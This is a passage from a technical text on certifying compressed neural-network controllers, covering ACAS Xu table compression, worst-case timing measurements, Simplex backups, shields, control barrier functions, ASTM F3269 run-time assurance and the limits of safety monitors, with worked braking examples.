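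In the certification argument, the table is the requirement, because authorities have already accepted it as part of the ACAS Xu standard. If the hybrid agrees with the table everywhere, the network's errors do not matter. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) presents this argument in a form intended for the draft standard ED-324. The argument is persuasive, but its definition of agreement is loose, because the network may give any of the advisories at a box's corners.

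A system that copies the table also copies its faults. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the five tables, one for each previous advisory, against ten properties that Katz and colleagues had proposed for the networks. Four of the properties failed in at least one table. The tables may be wrong in those situations, or the properties may not describe what the system should do.

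Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks gave the right advisory in 92% to 99% of situations that needed no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those that needed one. Some of the mismatch may come from different versions of the table, since Boniol and colleagues' tables cover about 450 million situations and the one Julian and colleagues compressed covered 120 million.

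Their alternative to a network is a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the input that stores repeated parts only once. It reproduces every advisory exactly and reduces the five tables from 4.7 gigabytes to 12 megabytes. However, it leaves out the scores, which the system needs to avoid several aircraft at once.

Christensen and colleagues built open-source hybrids for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS that give the table's advisory at every grid point and take up about 5 and 234 megabytes, respectively. The researchers estimate that more efficient storage could shrink the VerticalCAS hybrid to about 21 megabytes. Because the hybrids leave out the scores, a plain table with one byte per grid point would store the same advisories in about 2 megabytes for HorizontalCAS and 36 for VerticalCAS. An engineer compressing a table should therefore try exact methods first, because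 a network may add certification work without saving memory.

### Measuring response time on the target chip

A correct command can still arrive too late, so the relevant figure is the longest time from sensor reading to command. Rare delays may barely change the average. A feed-forward network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, but memory access and other programs make its running time vary.

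Boniol and colleagues timed the network and the decision diagram on several small computers, using 10 million random inputs. On a BeagleBone Green, the network took 0.51 milliseconds on average and 16.4 at most, compared with 0.007 and 5.8 for the diagram. The network's shortest time was 1.1 microseconds, which seems too short for its roughly 13,000 multiplications, so its average may not be reliable. On a configurable chip, the diagram always took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds.

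A longer test could reveal a slower response than any observed so far. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) used a small network to balance a pendulum with a new command every 4 milliseconds. The longest response in 10,000 measurements was 3.98 milliseconds. If the measurements are independent, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of responses are late. At 250 commands a second, that could still mean one late command every 13 seconds on average.

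A firm upper limit requires an analysis of the program's instructions and the processor's slowest behaviour. Whether or not engineers have such a limit, they should measure the following on the target chip:

- the longest response with the final compiled program and all other software running
- the longest response at the highest operating temperature, when some processors slow down
- the largest amount of memory in use
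- the difference between the program's outputs and the reference policy's on stored test inputs

The system also needs a rule for late commands. In the pendulum experiment, a simple backup controller takes over if the network does not deliver a new command in time.

### Switching to a simple backup

That backup is part of an arrangement called Simplex, which engineers developed in the 1990s to test new controllers safely. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple backup that engineers can analyse, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor must switch while the backup can still recover.

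Suppose the stopping vehicle is moving at v = 6 m/s, and its backup brakes at b = 5 m/s². The braking distance is v²/(2b) = 3.6 metres, but switching there would be too late. The monitor checks the vehicle every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act, so the network may have t = 0.3 seconds in which to accelerate. If its acceleration can reach a = 2 m/s², the distance needed is

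D = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) = 1.80 + 0.09 + 4.36 = 6.25 metres

At each check, the monitor must switch to the backup if the vehicle is 6.25 metres or less from the line. If the monitor waited until 3.6 metres, the vehicle could pass one check just outside that distance, keep accelerating and cross the line at about 5.1 m/s. The limit shrinks as the vehicle slows down, and the original stopping policy, approaching from 11 metres at 6 m/s, never reaches it. The monitor therefore does not interfere with an ordinary stop.

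The pendulum is harder to analyse because its monitor must track two angles and their rates of change. Nesti and colleagues combined these four numbers into an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of a region from which the backup should recover. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns to the network only when it falls below 0.1. This gap prevents rapid switching. In one test, a push triggered the switch to the backup.

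The network runs under Linux, while the monitor and backup run under a separate operating system on the same chip. If Linux crashes, the backup can still control the pendulum.

### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield checks each proposed action and blocks only those that are unsafe. At 6 metres from the line and 6 m/s, the Simplex monitor would switch to full braking. A shield would instead calculate the distance needed to stop after each action. Accelerating at 2 m/s² needs 6.25 metres, so the shield blocks it. Coasting needs 5.4 metres, so the shield allows it, and the network can stay in control.

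A control barrier function limits the action gradually as the machine approaches danger. For the stopping vehicle, one such function is

h = √(2bd) − v

where d is the distance to the line. The square root is the highest speed from which the brakes can still stop the vehicle in time, so h must not fall below zero. A filter allows only actions for which h falls no faster than αh, where α is a constant that the engineers choose.

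With α = 1 per second, a vehicle 10 metres from the line at 6 m/s has h = √(2bd) − v = 10 − 6 = 4, so h may fall by at most 4 per second. The vehicle's motion towards the line already lowers h by bv/√(2bd) = 3 per second, so the vehicle may accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². If the network commands 2 m/s², the filter reduces it to 1 m/s², but it passes any braking command unchanged at this distance. At 3.6 metres and the same speed, h is zero and the filter requires the full 5 m/s² of braking.

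This calculation assumes that the filter and the brakes react instantly, so a real system needs an extra margin for delays. The projection layers described earlier work similarly.

In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used a similar braking formula for a spacecraft that inspects another. Their filter also enforced speed limits and kept the spacecraft nearby. The policy had two hidden layers of 256 units, the same as the Duckietown driving policy. They tested it on three commercial processors and one built to tolerate radiation. The network and the fastest type of filter together produced a safe command in under 20 milliseconds. Filters that simulate a backup manoeuvre or solve nonlinear equations at each step need more computation.

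### ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269 is a voluntary aviation standard that describes how to use these monitors, backups and filters, together called run-time assurance, to keep a complex function within safe limits. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the 2021 version and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. According to the paper, run-time assurance is the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks.

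Its example is Auto GCAS, which takes over from a pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot takes the place of the complex controller, and the system contains no neural network, so it is a precedent for the arrangement but not for guarding a learned policy.

Run-time assurance is attractive because engineers can concentrate the strictest evidence on a small monitor and backup. But under EASA's rule on assurance levels, described earlier, the network may still need as much evidence as it would without a monitor, even if the monitor makes the aircraft safer.

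### What a monitor cannot supply

A monitor depends on correct sensing. If the distance reading in the braking example is 2 metres too long, the monitor switches when the vehicle is only 4.25 metres from the line, and the vehicle can cross it at about 4.5 m/s. A second copy of the monitor using the same reading would switch equally late. An independent sensor would help, provided the same conditions do not cause errors in both sensors.

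The backup must also be safe in every state where it might take over. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle can cross the line at about 4.7 m/s even though the monitor switched at the calculated distance. A surgical robot may need a different safe response at each stage. Nesti and colleagues checked the recoverable region in simulation with model parameters changed by 5% and found no errors, but they acknowledge that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee. They also note that one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region before the monitor reacts. To prevent this, the monitor would have to check the predicted next state rather than the current one.

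Frequent interventions make a machine less useful, and switching back and forth between two controllers can cause instability. The more often the monitor has to intervene, the more chances it has to fail. Suppose it misses one dangerous command in 100,000. If compression raises the rate of dangerous commands from one an hour to 100 an hour, one will get through about every 1,000 hours instead of every 100,000.

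Engineers should therefore count interventions for the reference and compressed policies in the same test scenarios. An increase after compression is a warning even if every run ends safely. But the count does not reveal every fault. The pruned stopping policy that never sets off again would cause no interventions, because a stationary vehicle is never about to cross the line.
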